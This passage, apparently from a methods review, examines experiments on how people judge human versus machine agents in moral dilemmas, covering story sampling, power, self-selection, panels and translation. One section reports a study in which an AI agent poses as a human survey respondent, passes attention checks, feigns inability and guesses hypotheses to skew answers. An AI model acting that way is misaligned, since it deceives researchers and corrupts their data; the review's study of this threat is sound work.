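The quality of the answers is also a problem. Three of the fifteen crashes were checks, in which the driver hit three people to spare one or two of the same age group. Only about 65% of participants gave these crashes the low ratings the researchers expected. In earlier pilots, some people who failed the checks said they had misunderstood the task, and more said they had answered untruthfully because they feared someone was monitoring them. Careless or insincere ratings would make a real difference between human and AI drivers harder to detect.

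In a second experiment, all the drivers were AIs and the researchers changed what came before the stories. Some participants voted in a fictional referendum on letting AI make ethical decisions, which the supporters always won. Others read that the government had already decided to allow it. Among people who opposed the idea, the vote made views of the AI's decisions more favourable and the imposed policy made them less favourable, although both groups then read about the same kind of crash.

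### A sample of one story

Researchers usually calculate the margin of error from the number of people who took part. That margin covers how much the results might vary if different people read the same story, but not how much they might vary with a different story. A trial of one robot story with 10,000 readers therefore gives a very precise answer about that story, while most conclusions are about machines in general.

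A mixed model can take both sources of uncertainty into account. Suppose that person *i* judges story *j*, and that *x* is 1 if the agent is a machine and 0 if it is human. The rating is then:

*y*ᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁*x*ᵢⱼ + *u*ᵢ + *v*ⱼ + *w*ⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here β₀ is the average rating of a human, and β₁ is the average gap between machine and human across all stories of the kind. The term *u*ᵢ allows for people who are generally harsh or lenient, and *v*ⱼ for stories that attract harsh or lenient ratings whoever the agent is. The important term is *w*ⱼ, the amount by which the gap in story *j* differs from the average gap. Whatever is left over goes into *e*ᵢⱼ. The model treats *u*, *v* and *w* as random effects, meaning that it regards the people and the stories in the experiment as samples from larger populations. (If each person judges both humans and machines, the model also needs a term for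 people whose personal gap is larger or smaller than average.)

Suppose the average gap is 0.2 standard deviations, and the gap varies from story to story with a standard deviation of 0.4. If the gaps follow a bell curve, zero lies half a standard deviation below the average (0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5), so about 31% of stories have a gap in the opposite direction. If a researcher has picked one of these stories, recruiting more readers makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct its direction.

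With several stories, their peculiarities partly cancel out. The uncertainty that comes from stories is 0.4 divided by the square root of the number of stories:

| Stories | Uncertainty due to stories | Chance that their average gap has the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 31% |
| 5 | 0.18 | 13% |
| 10 | 0.13 | 6% |
| 20 | 0.09 | 1% |

Researchers can use more stories without recruiting more participants. If 1,000 people each give one rating, the uncertainty due to people is about 0.06 however the researchers divide them among stories. But the total uncertainty falls from about 0.41 if everyone reads the same story to about 0.11 if 50 people read each of 20 stories.

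The example also suggests why this literature contains so many contradictions. If two laboratories each choose one story at random, and test it on so many people that only the choice of story is left to chance, they will find gaps in opposite directions about 43% of the time, even if neither makes a mistake.

A standard deviation of 0.4 is plausible. The eight effect sizes that Bigman and Gray reported for driving, parole, surgery and drone strikes have a standard deviation of about 0.47, and the limited number of participants explains only a little of that variation. But their average is about 1.1, so less than 1% of similar stories would reverse the result if the same pattern held. A different story would therefore probably still show an aversion to machines as decision-makers, though the size of the aversion could change. The results on blame are more likely to reverse. For an agent that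 held back in the chute story, the gap had a *d* of 0.36. Even if that were the true average over all such stories, the gap would reverse in nearly one story in five with a standard deviation of 0.4.

The eight rescue experiments all used the same boating accident, and the method used to pool their results was meant to describe those experiments, not to generalise beyond them. The appearance experiments used more stories, three in 2021 and up to five in the follow-up, but averaged each person's ratings across stories before the analysis, which removed the differences between stories. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* has 5,625 ratings, but its model allows only for differences between people, not between its nine stories. One unusual story could therefore noticeably change the weights on harm and intention.

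Even with the missing term added, three or five stories are too few to estimate how much the gap varies. Researchers also choose vivid conflicts that will divide opinion, rather than drawing stories at random, so even 20 trolley stories may provide little evidence about attitudes to the duller decisions that machines usually make.

### Is the variation error or judgment?

Someone could reply that answers can reasonably depend on the story. If a victim caused the accident, that is a reason to treat the case differently, and many moral theories would agree that it matters whether an agent uses a person as a means. If so, *w*ⱼ contains the participants' moral views rather than noise, and averaging over it would be like averaging a court's sentences for theft and murder.

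The rescue experiments give this reply some support, because they varied both guilt, which plausibly matters, and social status, which plausibly doesn't. English speakers rated saving the guilty 2.3 points less acceptable than saving the innocent. In another experiment, researchers told 446 participants about a single drunk boater and changed one word to give the boater high or low social status. Approval of saving the fisherman was 0.43 points higher when the boater had high status. Few people would defend that difference on principle, but it is much smaller than the effect of guilt.

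The reply is weaker as an explanation of why people judge humans and machines differently. If people judge robots more harshly for breaking the norm that stands out most, they should have done so in the experiment with one drunk boater, where saving the boater plainly broke such a norm. There was no significant gap in that experiment, and the researchers suggest that the sample was too small or the case too obvious. For cases where all the victims were equally guilty or equally innocent, the researchers expected people to least like the robot's rescue of one drunk fisherman instead of two drunk boaters, but people least liked the rescue of one innocent fisherman instead of two innocent boaters. If researchers identify the most important norm only after seeing the ratings, their explanation can fit almost any result.

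A study could separate judgment from error by writing each story in several versions. Some would differ only in phrasing, and others in one fact, such as who was drunk. Before the experiment, a separate group of people would say which facts ought to matter and which norm is most important in each story, without rating any robot. The researchers could then split the story term in two:

*w*ⱼ = γ*z*ⱼ + *r*ⱼ

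In this equation, *z*ⱼ is 1 if the agent breaks the norm that the separate group identified and 0 otherwise, γ is the extra penalty for a machine that breaks it, and *r*ⱼ is the variation that the norm doesn't explain. If the answers reflect moral judgment, γ should be clearly different from zero and predict the ratings of new stories, and rewording a story without changing its facts should have little effect on its ratings. If rewording changes the ratings as much as changing the facts does, the variation is mostly error.

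Researchers could also show some participants two versions side by side and ask whether the difference justifies different answers. People who judged the drunk boaters harshly would probably still think the drunkenness matters. But people who had approved less of an android because of its face might decide that the face shouldn't matter, and their second answer would then be better evidence of what they think a robot should do.

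## Are the samples large enough, and do they include the right people?

Experiments that compare humans and robots often have too few participants, so chance can hide a real difference or exaggerate it. Recruiting more people reduces this problem but doesn't make a sample representative. The Moral Machine has plenty of volunteers, but they may not resemble the public, and adding more volunteers like them would only give a more precise estimate of that group's views. A newer problem is that some answers from paid online panels may not come from people.

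### How many people does a small gap need?

In Chen and Xie's mine train experiment, 73.1% of participants said that the repairman should switch the train and 78.7% said the same of the robot. The experiment had 1,002 participants, but only about 250 read each version, so this comparison used about half of them. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves a result, is:

SE = √(0.731 × 0.269 / 250 + 0.787 × 0.213 / 250) ≈ 0.038

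To count as significant, a gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors, or about 7.5 percentage points. If the true gap were the 5.6 points that Chen and Xie found, only about 31% of experiments of the same size would find a gap that large. The table shows how this percentage changes with the number of people.

| People per version | Smallest significant gap | Power if the true gap is 5.6 points |
|---|---|---|
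| 50 | 16.7 points | 10% |
| 100 | 11.8 points | 15% |
| 250 | 7.5 points | 31% |
| 500 | 5.3 points | 55% |
| 910 | 3.9 points | 80% |

Researchers usually aim for a power of 80%, which here would take about 910 people per version. With 250 people per version, the statistically significant gaps would average about 10 points, nearly twice the true gap.

Bigman and Gray had about 120 people per version in most of their studies of aversion to machine decisions, and the smallest gap in those studies had an effect size (*d*) of 0.62. A study of that size has about a 99% chance of detecting a gap that large. Their samples were therefore large enough for their main finding, but samples this small are a good reason to doubt small differences in what people think humans and robots should do.

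### Comparing two gaps

Claims that people hold humans and robots to different rules depend on whether the gap between judgments of two choices is different for a human than for a robot. Statisticians call this difference between gaps an interaction, and measuring it as precisely as a single gap takes four times as many people.

An experiment could test whether mentioning the programmers removes the 5.6-point gap between the robot and the repairman. If it did, the gap would be 5.6 points without the mention and zero with it, so the difference to detect would still be 5.6 points. If the mention only halved the gap, the experiment would need sixteen times as many people as a test of the gap itself.

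| Question | Difference to detect | People needed in total for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a gap? | 5.6 points | 1,800 |
| Does mentioning the programmers remove it? | 5.6 points | 7,300 |
| Does mentioning the programmers halve it? | 2.8 points | 29,000 |

Blame is easier to study because the gaps are larger relative to the spread of the answers. In Komatsu and colleagues' chute experiment, the robot received 9.4 points more blame than the human for holding back and 1.2 points more for acting, a difference of 8.2 points. The answers had a standard deviation of about 26 points. A new experiment would need about 240 people to test the gap for holding back, but about 1,270 to test whether that gap is larger than the gap for acting.

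The first Chinese trolley experiment had 195 students in four groups and found no interaction. An experiment of that size would have only about a 19% chance of detecting a true difference of 8.2 points, so this result is weak evidence that no difference exists. Small samples may also help explain why the 2015 result shrank. The 2015 experiment had 47 people per version, so a contrast in wrongness judgments had to be about 24 points to count as significant. The third study of 2016 found a contrast of 11 points, which the 2015 experiment would probably have missed.

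### When is "no difference" a finding?

Chen and Xie's permissibility results were identical for the repairman and the robot, at 71.1%, but the margin of error is about 8 points either way. The true figure could be higher for the robot by about as much as in the 2015 data, so the identical results are not strong evidence that people apply one standard to both.

Researchers who want to show that two groups are alike can use an equivalence test. They first choose the smallest difference that would matter, then test whether the data rule out differences that large or larger in either direction. To do this, they calculate a 90% confidence interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the observed difference, and check that all of it lies within the chosen limits.

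The interval for the robot's lead on permissibility runs from about −6.8 to 6.6 points, which would pass a test with limits of 10 points but fail one with limits of 5. For "should", it runs from −0.7 to 11.9, which fails even the 10-point test. The experiment therefore shows neither that people expect different things of the robot and the repairman nor that they expect roughly the same. If there were no gap in permissibility, researchers would need about 1,400 people per version for an 80% chance of passing the 5-point test.

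Researchers should also decide, before they see the data, how small a gap must be to count as negligible. Otherwise, they can choose limits that fit the result. No formula provides the right limits, because a gap of 5 points might be trivial to a manufacturer choosing a default but important to a psychologist whose theory predicts no gap.

### Why millions of volunteers can still mislead

These calculations treat participants as if researchers had drawn them at random from the population of interest. When people choose whether to take part, their reasons for doing so may be related to their answers. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the error in a sample's average is then:

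error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × *σ*

Here *f* is the share of the population in the sample, *σ* is the standard deviation of the answers across the population, and *ρ* is the correlation across the whole population between taking part and the answer a person would give. Random sampling keeps *ρ* extremely close to zero, but self-selection does not.

The formula also gives an effective sample size, which is the number of randomly chosen people whose average would be about equally accurate. The squared error of a random sample of *n* people is typically *σ*² / *n*. Setting this equal to the square of the error above gives:

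effective sample size ≈ *f* / (1 − *f*) × 1 / *ρ*²

The Moral Machine's largest national sample had 448,125 people. If they came from a country with 250 million adults, *f* is about 0.0018. If *ρ* is 0.005, the effective sample size is then about 72.

Even a correlation of 0.005 can cause a large error. Suppose opinion on some question is evenly split, and about 20 in every 10,000 people on one side visit the website, compared with 16 in every 10,000 on the other. Then *ρ* is about 0.005, and about 56% of the visitors are on the first side. The usual margin of error for 448,125 people is only 0.15 percentage points, so the result would look extremely precise but be wrong by nearly 6 points.

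| Assumed *ρ* | Effective sample size | Error if opinion is evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | about 1,800 | 1.2 points |
| 0.005 | 72 | 5.9 points |
| 0.01 | 18 | 11.8 points |

Nobody knows which row is closest for the Moral Machine. Meng explains that researchers cannot estimate *ρ* from the sample, because everyone in it took part. He estimated it at about −0.005 for a large 2016 survey by comparing the responses with the votes Donald Trump later received. No similar record exists of what the public thinks about car crashes, so the figure of 72 is only an illustration.

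Some of the Moral Machine's results are stronger than others. Players worldwide spared women in about 56% of choices, and an error of 6 points could account for that entire majority. They spared the young in 74.5% of choices, which would remain a clear majority even with an error of that size.

This kind of error occurs even in large surveys. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) compared surveys with official vaccination records. In May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated the share of American adults who had received a first COVID-19 vaccine dose by 17 percentage points. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses a week overestimated it by 14 points.

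The designers of one of the surveys replied in *Big data, big problems* (2021) that no single number can sum up a survey's quality. They pointed out that Meng's framework covers only sampling bias and doesn't show how well a survey tracks trends. A biased sample can measure change accurately if the bias stays constant. Random assignment also keeps a comparison of human and machine fair in a self-selected sample, though the gap could be larger or smaller among everyone else.

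### Who played the Moral Machine?

Awad and colleagues know little about most of their 2.3 million players, because only 492,921, about one in five, completed the optional demographic survey that they analysed. Most of these were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. According to the paper's reporting summary, women made up 27% of a larger group of 586,000 people with demographic data.

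To see whether this imbalance mattered, Awad and colleagues used post-stratification, which gives more weight to people from groups that are underrepresented in the sample. If women are 27% of the players but half of the population, for example, each woman's answers count nearly twice as much as before. The researchers weighted the American players to match a large government survey on gender, age, income and education. The nine effects kept the same direction and order, except for the preference between passengers and pedestrians, which was the second smallest effect.

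This is good evidence that the excess of young men did not create the main preferences, at least in the United States. But the check was always likely to succeed, because the measured traits barely predicted how people played. Weighting also can't correct for unmeasured traits. A young man who seeks out a website about self-driving cars may think differently about them from one who doesn't, and giving all young men less weight doesn't remove that difference.

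Interest in technology is a plausible example of such a trait. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) asked people whether they would join a survey panel that combines human and AI respondents. Those likely to join had a more positive attitude to AI than those who were not (3.63 against 3.13 on average), and were more often male and further to the political right. The two groups did not differ in education, so weighting by education would not have corrected the difference in attitude. People were only predicting what they would do, but the results suggest that volunteers for studies about AI may like AI more than others do.

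Awad and colleagues argue that their sample probably resembles the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who will be the first to use driverless cars. That would make it useful for predicting what early buyers want, but it is less useful for deciding whom cars should protect, since pedestrians who never buy one face the same risk. In George Mason University's *When it comes to driverless cars, internet survey shouldn't influence policy*, the philosopher Jesse Kirkpatrick objected that the survey leaves out people without internet access and that players may not have taken their choices seriously. Post-stratification doesn't address either problem.

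*Should it stay, or swerve?* (Habla, Kataria and colleagues, 2024) provides a partial check on the Moral Machine's results. It surveyed 1,317 people in Sweden, a sample its authors describe as representative, about a self-driving car that can either hit a fallen rock, killing its passengers, or swerve and kill pedestrians. Participants spared the pedestrians in 78% of choices when everyone was an adult and nobody had broken a rule, in 61% when the pedestrians were jaywalking, and in 89% when they were children. Age and lawfulness therefore influence people outside the Moral Machine's audience too, and in the same direction.

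The effect sizes are harder to compare because in the Swedish story, unlike in the Moral Machine, sparing the pedestrians always meant staying on course, so a dislike of swerving could raise all three figures. To test the effect of self-selection directly, researchers could give the same dilemmas to volunteers and to a probability sample, in which each member of the population has a known chance of selection.

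### Paid panels

Many of the other experiments recruited people through Prolific or Mechanical Turk. Even when researchers set quotas, the participants within each quota are still volunteers.

Quotas can also be too broad. About 38% of Chen and Xie's participants were 55 or older, which is close to the share among American adults. But a quarter of the sample was aged 55 to 64, and fewer than 13% were 65 or older, an age group that makes up more than a fifth of American adults. Only a handful of participants were over 75, too few to show much about what elderly people think of robots.

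Probability panels invite people chosen at random from a list of residents or addresses. According to *Survey Experience and Nonresponse in an Online Probability Panel* (2025), these panels cost much more than panels that anyone can join, but produce markedly better data. Some self-selection remains, since people can decline the invitation.

Members of panels that anyone can join also tend to take more surveys, as *Public opinion trends in American society* (2026) points out. Someone who has already judged a dozen trolley problems may have an answer ready or may guess what the researchers are looking for. If the same people take part in several experiments, those experiments are less independent than they look.

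Some participants don't read the story carefully. In 2020, Bigman and Gray excluded about a fifth of their British and American sample for failing attention checks. If a fifth of participants answered at random and stayed in the data, a real gap of 5.6 points would be measured as about 4.5. Researchers would then need about 1,600 people per version for 80% power, instead of 910.

Some participants are not who they say they are. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a trade in Mechanical Turk accounts, which people buy to earn money from surveys. Some buyers live outside the United States and speak little English. Their answers could easily be mistaken for careless answers from Americans.

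### Answers written by language models

Attention checks work only if software and inattentive people fail them. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that takes surveys while posing as a person of a given age, education and income. It passed nearly all the standard checks, remembered its earlier answers and pretended to be unable to do tasks that few humans can do. It could also often guess a researcher's hypothesis and give answers that supported it. This is a particular danger for experiments about robots and humans, because the purpose of these experiments is often easy to guess.

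Westwood showed that an AI can complete a survey undetected, but not that many do. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) objected in *Reply to Westwood* that he had not tested the agent inside a managed panel, where it would need a credible account and a long record of normal behaviour. They also complained that he had withheld his code. The journal rejected their reply, and two of the five authors have worked for or advised Prolific, but the distinction they draw is sound.

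Later studies tried to measure how common the problem is. In one funded by Prolific and described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from twelve companies contained text that a human probably hadn't written, compared with about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Westwood pointed out that Prolific has a financial interest in the result and that outsiders cannot test its detection tool.

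Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, used public materials and first tried their tests on 211 people in person, only 2.4% of whom failed. Online, the failure rate was 6% on Prolific, 41% on Mechanical Turk and between 9% and 20% on five other platforms. The Prolific rate was not significantly different from the in-person rate, but only 200 people were from Prolific.

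The suspect answers also changed a result about the ethics of AI. When the researchers asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, those who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, and those who passed gave 1.04. Mechanical Turk participants at first seemed far more tolerant than the people tested in person (2.33 against 0.86), but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers excluded those who had failed. Some of those who failed may have been humans who used AI and saw nothing wrong with it, but researchers would want to know about them too.

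These tests can miss people who only ask a chatbot for help. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, found that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot study copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. This doesn't prove that they used AI, though many of the answers read as if they had. The team, which includes Rahwan of the Moral Machine project, warns that AI answers tend to be too alike and to reflect Western views, so they could make people seem to agree more than they do.

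The best-known experiments avoid this problem because they were run before chatbots were widely available. These are the mine train studies of 2015 and 2016, Bigman and Gray's experiments and the Moral Machine. Newer studies are more exposed, such as Chen and Xie's 2025 experiment on Prolific, which asked for written explanations.

The effect of AI-generated answers on a comparison depends on how the AI agents respond. If 6% of the answers came from agents that approved of the robot and the repairman equally often, a true gap of 5.6 points would shrink only to about 5.3. But if those agents guessed the hypothesis, and always approved when the robot switched the train and never when the repairman did, they would create a gap of 6 points even if the human participants saw no difference.

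## Do the findings hold across countries and cultures?

Most experiments comparing human and machine agents took place in the United States, Europe, Japan or China. Larger international studies of moral dilemmas have mostly found preferences in the same direction, such as for saving more lives instead of fewer, but the strength of those preferences varies by country. These differences are hard to measure because many national samples are small and translation may slightly change a question's meaning. Two of the largest studies covered only human agents.

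### Three clusters of countries

The Moral Machine is the main source for the idea that moral preferences about machines vary by region. Awad and colleagues calculated its nine AMCEs separately for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 players. The smallest of these samples had 101 people and the largest had 448,125. The researchers then standardised each AMCE, which puts all nine on the same scale:

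*z* = (country's AMCE − average of all countries) / standard deviation across countries

Each country then has nine *z*-scores, and the distance between two countries' scores shows how differently their players answered. To group the countries, the researchers used hierarchical clustering, which starts with 130 separate countries and keeps merging groups until only one is left. At each step, their version (Ward's method) makes the merger that adds least to the variation within groups. For groups A and B, with *n*ᴬ and *n*ᴮ countries, the added variation is:

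*n*ᴬ*n*ᴮ / (*n*ᴬ + *n*ᴮ) × (distance between the two groups' averages)²

The researchers cut the resulting tree into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster includes Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The preference for young and high-status characters was weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern cluster. The Southern cluster also had an unusually strong preference for women and fit people, and a weaker preference for humans over pets than the other clusters.

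Standardising makes it hard to see how large these differences are. The paper plots the effect of age for 87 countries on a scale from about 0.4 to 0.6, which corresponds to sparing the young in 70% to 80% of choices. If every country had fallen between 0.49 and 0.51, the *z*-scores could have looked just as far apart.

There is some good evidence that the clusters reflect real cultural differences. The researchers got nearly the same tree when they used only answers from players who had not opened the written descriptions, so translation of those descriptions can't explain it. The grouping also matched an existing map of world cultures better than random groupings did. Across 72 countries, the difference between a country's answers and those of the United States correlated at 0.49 with its cultural distance from the United States, as measured by the World Values Survey.

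Hierarchical clustering returns clusters from any data, including random numbers. A grouping that does better than a random one doesn't show that the world has three distinct moral cultures, because neighbouring countries would also be grouped together if preferences changed gradually from one region to the next. Awad and colleagues compared how well different numbers of clusters fitted the data, but even the best-fitting number can fit poorly.

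Countries are also not independent of one another. Argentina and Uruguay share a language, a main religion and much of their history, so similar answers from both are weaker evidence than similar answers from two unrelated countries. If all 72 countries were independent, the margin of error for the correlation of 0.49 would run from about 0.29 to 0.65. If they provided only as much information as 20 independent countries, a number chosen for illustration, it would run from about 0.06 to 0.77.

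### How noisy are the small countries?

With two age dilemmas per session, the 101 players in the smallest country made 202 choices about age if each played once. Suppose they really had the worldwide preference, which is to spare the young 74.5% of the time:

- Standard error of the share: √(0.745 × 0.255 / 202) ≈ 0.031
- Standard error of the AMCE, which is twice the share minus 1: 2 × 0.031 ≈ 0.061
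- Margin of error: 1.96 × 0.061 ≈ 0.12

Chance alone could then put this country's AMCE anywhere from 0.37 to 0.61, which is wider than the whole scale on the paper's plot. The margin shrinks quickly with more players:

| Players | Choices about age | Margin of error for the AMCE |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 202 | ±0.12 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | ±0.04 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | ±0.01 |
| 448,125 | 896,250 | ±0.002 |

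These figures are approximate because some people played more than one session, which reduces the margin of error, and one person's choices tend to be alike, which increases it. The clustering treats a country with 101 players the same as one with 448,125, so the positions of the smallest countries in the tree are partly due to chance.

Noise could also inflate the correlation with cultural distance. A distance can't be negative, so random errors in a country's nine scores usually make it look further from the United States than it is. These errors tend to be larger for countries with few players. If those countries also tend to be culturally distant from the United States, noise alone would produce some correlation. Repeating the calculation with only well-sampled countries would show how much this matters.

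### Trolley judgments in 45 countries

In *Situational factors shape moral judgments in the trolley dilemma* (2022), Bago, Kovacs and colleagues used the three Moral Machine clusters to test an older finding about human agents. Joshua Greene and colleagues had reported in 2009 that people find a sacrifice less acceptable when it takes personal force, such as pushing a man off a footbridge with a pole instead of dropping him through a trapdoor with a switch. Bago and colleagues repeated these experiments as a registered report, and 27,502 people in 45 countries completed them.

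The planned main analysis excluded 80.6% of these people. The most common reason, which applied to 52.7% of participants, was that they already knew about dilemmas of this kind. Greene had warned about this before the study began, in comments published in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. Someone who reads about the trapdoor and remembers the version with pushing may compare the two, although each person is meant to see only one.

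Personal force made the sacrifice less acceptable in all three clusters, both in the trolley story and in a similar story about a speedboat. The effect remained when the researchers included people who already knew the dilemmas, and when they excluded nobody. The table shows the effect size (*d*) in the main analysis.

| Cluster | Trolley story | Speedboat story |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 0.38 | 0.59 |
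| Southern | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Western | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The effect has the same direction in every cell, but it is largest in the Southern cluster for one story and in the Eastern cluster for the other. Each figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.2, so the order may be due to chance. Either way, the trolley story alone is not enough to conclude that people in Southern countries object most to personal force.

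People in every cluster also found it less acceptable to use someone's death as a means of saving others than to cause it as a side effect. Greene's group had found that personal force matters more when the death is a means, but Bago and colleagues' evidence for this effect was less consistent. They used Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are if an effect exists than if it doesn't. They required a value above 10 to conclude that an effect existed, and below 0.1 to conclude that it didn't. In the trolley story, the Bayes factor for this effect was over 100 billion in the Western cluster, 9.4 in the Southern cluster and 0.6 in the Eastern cluster.

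These results don't show that the effect is specific to Western countries. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 people in each cluster, but after exclusions only the Western cluster reached that number, with 2,971. The Southern cluster had 690 and the Eastern had 323. A reviewer had also recommended testing the difference between clusters directly.

Bago and colleagues also predicted that personal force and intention would matter more in collectivist countries, where people tend to emphasise their obligations to a group more. The Bayes factors for this prediction were 1.2 for the trolley story and 0.9 for the speedboat story, so the data provided almost no evidence for or against it. When the researchers included all participants, they found moderate support for the prediction in the speedboat story, but they had not planned that analysis, so the role of collectivism remains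 unclear.

### The man in blue

The Moral Machine website also had a "Classic" mode, in which a man rather than a machine faced the dilemma. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports what 70,000 players decided this "man in blue" should do in the standard trolley dilemma, the footbridge dilemma, and a version where the track loops back towards the five people and one person's body stops the trolley.

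Averaged across the 42 countries, 81% of players chose the sacrifice in the side-track version, 72% in the loop version and 51% in the footbridge version. The order was the same in every country. The players were volunteers, and about three quarters of those who completed a survey were men. But a separate project, Many Labs 2, found much the same pattern. In 16 of its 19 countries, people were significantly more willing to sacrifice someone in the loop version than in the footbridge version.

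The strength of these preferences varied more. Differences between countries that are due only to chance should shrink as the samples grow. Variation in the gap between the side track and the loop did shrink, but the gap between the loop and the footbridge still varied considerably among countries with large samples. This suggests that culture affects how people feel about pushing someone.

Much of the variation was within regions. The United States was among the Western countries most willing to accept a sacrifice, and China and Japan were among the least willing Eastern ones. Studies that compare only these countries can therefore exaggerate the difference between East and West. In the 42-country study, Awad and colleagues also found that people were more willing to accept a sacrifice in countries where new relationships are easier to form. The correlations were 0.56 to 0.67 across 23 countries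 and reached 0.95 within Asia, but the reported *p*-values imply that the Asian figure comes from only six countries.

These two studies are good evidence that trolley experiments can produce the same pattern in many languages. They are only indirect evidence about attitudes to machines, because the participants judged only human decisions. People in all 42 countries could agree about the man who faces the trolley dilemma and still disagree about whether a robot in his place deserves more blame.

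### Does the question mean the same thing everywhere?

To compare countries, researchers need measurement invariance, which means that a question measures the same thing in every group. A simple way to describe a participant's answer is:

rating = *a* + *b* × opinion

Here *a* is how high people tend to rate regardless of their opinion, and *b* is how much their rating changes when their opinion changes. If either differs between countries, people with the same opinion will give different ratings.

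Translation can cause a more serious problem. The Spanish word *culpa*, for example, can mean either fault or guilt. Someone might think a robot was at fault for a death but could not be guilty, because it has no conscience. With a human, fault and guilt are harder to separate. A Spanish speaker who reads *culpa* as guilt could therefore give the robot a lower rating than an English speaker with the same opinion, even if both give the human the same rating.

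Suppose people in two countries have identical opinions, and people in the first give a human 40 points of blame and a robot 50. The table shows the scores that people in the second could give.

| What differs in the second country | Human | Robot | Robot minus human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| People mark everything 10 points higher | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| People use only 60% of the range | 24 | 30 | 6 |
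| The word for "blame" suggests guilt, which lowers the robot's rating by 15 points | 40 | 35 | −5 |

In the second row, a comparison of average blame between the countries would be wrong, but the gap in blame between robot and human would be right. In the third, the gap has the right direction but the wrong size, and in the last, even the direction is wrong. Asking about both the robot and the human in each country therefore solves some translation problems but not all.

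Translation can also change the meaning of "should". A German version of the Moral Machine's question could be "Was soll das Auto tun?" or "Was sollte das Auto tun?" The first is closer to asking what the car should be told to do, and the second to asking what would be right. Many researchers check a translation by having someone else translate it back into English, but both of these sentences could come back as "What should the car do?"

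Bago and colleagues checked their translations more thoroughly. After the translation back into English, the translators discussed any discrepancies, two people from outside academia read the result, and local researchers suggested adjustments for their own participants. Even so, 19% of people in the Eastern cluster found the material confusing, compared with 12% in the Southern and 9% in the Western. Bago and colleagues suggest that some participants may have struggled with the speedboat story because it was written for Americans. Such confusion can make a real effect look weaker in countries where the translation works least well.

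Pictures, too, can mean different things in different countries. Moral Machine players in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians crossing against the signal. Awad and colleagues think this is because people there see such rules broken more often. If so, some players see ordinary behaviour in a picture that others see as a clear offence. The result could then reflect what people think of crossing on red rather than how much weight they think a car should give to lawbreaking.

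Researchers can test for measurement invariance by asking several questions about the same attitude and checking whether the answers are related in the same way in each country. They can't run this test with a single question about blame.

### Humans and machines in several countries

Only a few experiments have asked people in several countries to judge both a human and a machine. Komatsu and colleagues found similar patterns of blame in Japan and the United States, though only the Japanese participants were clearly more permissive towards the robot. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024) also included Germany. Its 307 participants read about a human or an AI pilot who deliberately bombs soldiers trying to surrender.

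*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reports that people in the United States, Japan and Germany all held the human pilot more morally responsible than the AI. They also held the commander more responsible for sending the AI than for sending the human. The effect size for the pilot comparison was 0.62 in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. With only 87 to 117 people per country, each figure has a margin of error of about 0.4, and the overall test for a difference between countries was not significant (*p* = 0.09). The experiment therefore supports the view that the effect runs in the same direction in all three countries, but it can't show whether the effect is really twice as large in Germany as in the United States. The paper also notes that all three countries are rich, industrialised democracies with educated populations.

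A broader study, *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application* (Dong, Conway and colleagues, 2026), measured fear of machines but did not compare machines with humans. It surveyed 500 people in each country, with samples representative in age and gender. The countries included Nigeria, South Africa, India, Brazil and Mexico. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how afraid they were of AI working as a judge, doctor, manager, care worker, religious worker or journalist.

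AI judges were the most feared or second most feared of the six jobs in all 20 countries. This agrees with Bigman and Gray's finding that people are averse to a computer making parole decisions, and it adds evidence from regions that most of the experiments have missed. The ranking also doesn't depend much on how people in each country use the scale, because someone who marks every fear 10 points higher still puts the six jobs in the same order.

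The level of fear varied by country, averaging above 64 across the six jobs in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and below 53 in Turkey, Japan and China. To see whether chance could explain this, Dong and colleagues created 20 artificial countries by drawing people at random from the whole sample. Average fear of AI in a given job had a standard deviation of 1 to 2 points across the artificial countries and about 4 to 6 across the real ones. The differences are therefore not just sampling noise, though they could still come partly from translation or from how people use the scale.

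Levels of fear of AI don't follow the Moral Machine's country clusters. Saudi Arabia and Japan are both in the Eastern cluster but are near opposite ends of the range. Dong and colleagues tested whether fear was related to national wealth, the rule of law, individualism and other traits, and found no significant correlations. But with only 20 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant. The Moral Machine's correlations with such traits were between 0.29 and 0.50, so Dong and colleagues could easily have missed correlations of that size.

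The evidence has large gaps, especially for Africa. The diagram of the Moral Machine's clusters names only ten African countries, and the 42-country study includes none. Latin America is better covered, with four countries in that study and many more in the clusters. India is in both, but the Moral Machine was not available in Hindi, Bengali or any language native to sub-Saharan Africa. Many players in these regions would have had to play in a second language, which can change how people judge dilemmas. Bago and colleagues excluded non-native speakers for this reason. Dong and colleagues' data from Nigeria and South Africa partly fill the gap, but they don't show whether people there would blame a robot more than a human for the same act.

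### Direction and strength

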